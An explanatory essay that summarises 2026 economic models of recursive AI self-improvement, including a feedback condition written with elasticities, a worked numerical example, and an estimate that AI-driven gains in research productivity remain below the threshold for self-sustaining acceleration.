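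In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. They start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the computing power for training. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

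Their model has two feedback loops. Past progress affects how hard the next improvement is to find. Past progress also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here C is AI capability and Ȧ is the rate at which efficiency improves. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same.

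For example, suppose ideas get harder to find, so the first term is 0.5. Suppose also that 1 percent more efficiency gives 0.5 percent more capability, and 1 percent more capability speeds up improvements by 0.8 percent. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.9, so the growth rate falls by about 7 percent each time efficiency doubles. If 1 percent more capability sped up improvements by 1.2 percent instead, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise by about 7 percent with each doubling.

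Good leaves out this comparison. A machine can design a better machine without starting an intelligence explosion if each improvement is sufficiently harder than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with Epoch's index. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, which are programs that write and test software largely on their own. That is below the threshold, but the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

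The 9 percent is a rough figure. Engineers are only one part of research, and experiments also need computing power, which may become the bottleneck once code is easy to write. Past gains in efficiency also depended on growing computing power, and shortages of electricity or money could slow that growth.

The spacing of Epoch's index, however, doesn't affect the comparison. If Epoch gave two points wherever it now gives one, the threshold would be 7.2 percent per point and the estimate 4.4 percent, so the estimate would fall short by the same proportion. Capability appears in the formula once as a cause and once as an effect, so stretching its scale makes one elasticity smaller and the other larger by the same factor. The result relates computing power saved to the speed of further savings, and both have proper units. A comparison of patents with earnings can get around the lack of a unit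 for human ability in the same way.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Self-amplification depends on how strong the feedback is compared with how fast research gets harder, and it needn't begin at any particular level of capability. It could start before anyone notices an acceleration. Fast progress can have other causes, so the faster rise in Anthropic's index scores that METR reported in November 2026 doesn't by itself show that progress has become self-sustaining. Improvements shared between companies could make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single company is.

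These models concern the returns to AI capability in AI research, where a computer can run most of the experiments and check many of the results. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter for the rest of the economy. AI systems might keep getting better at making training cheaper while their ability to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty improves much more slowly.
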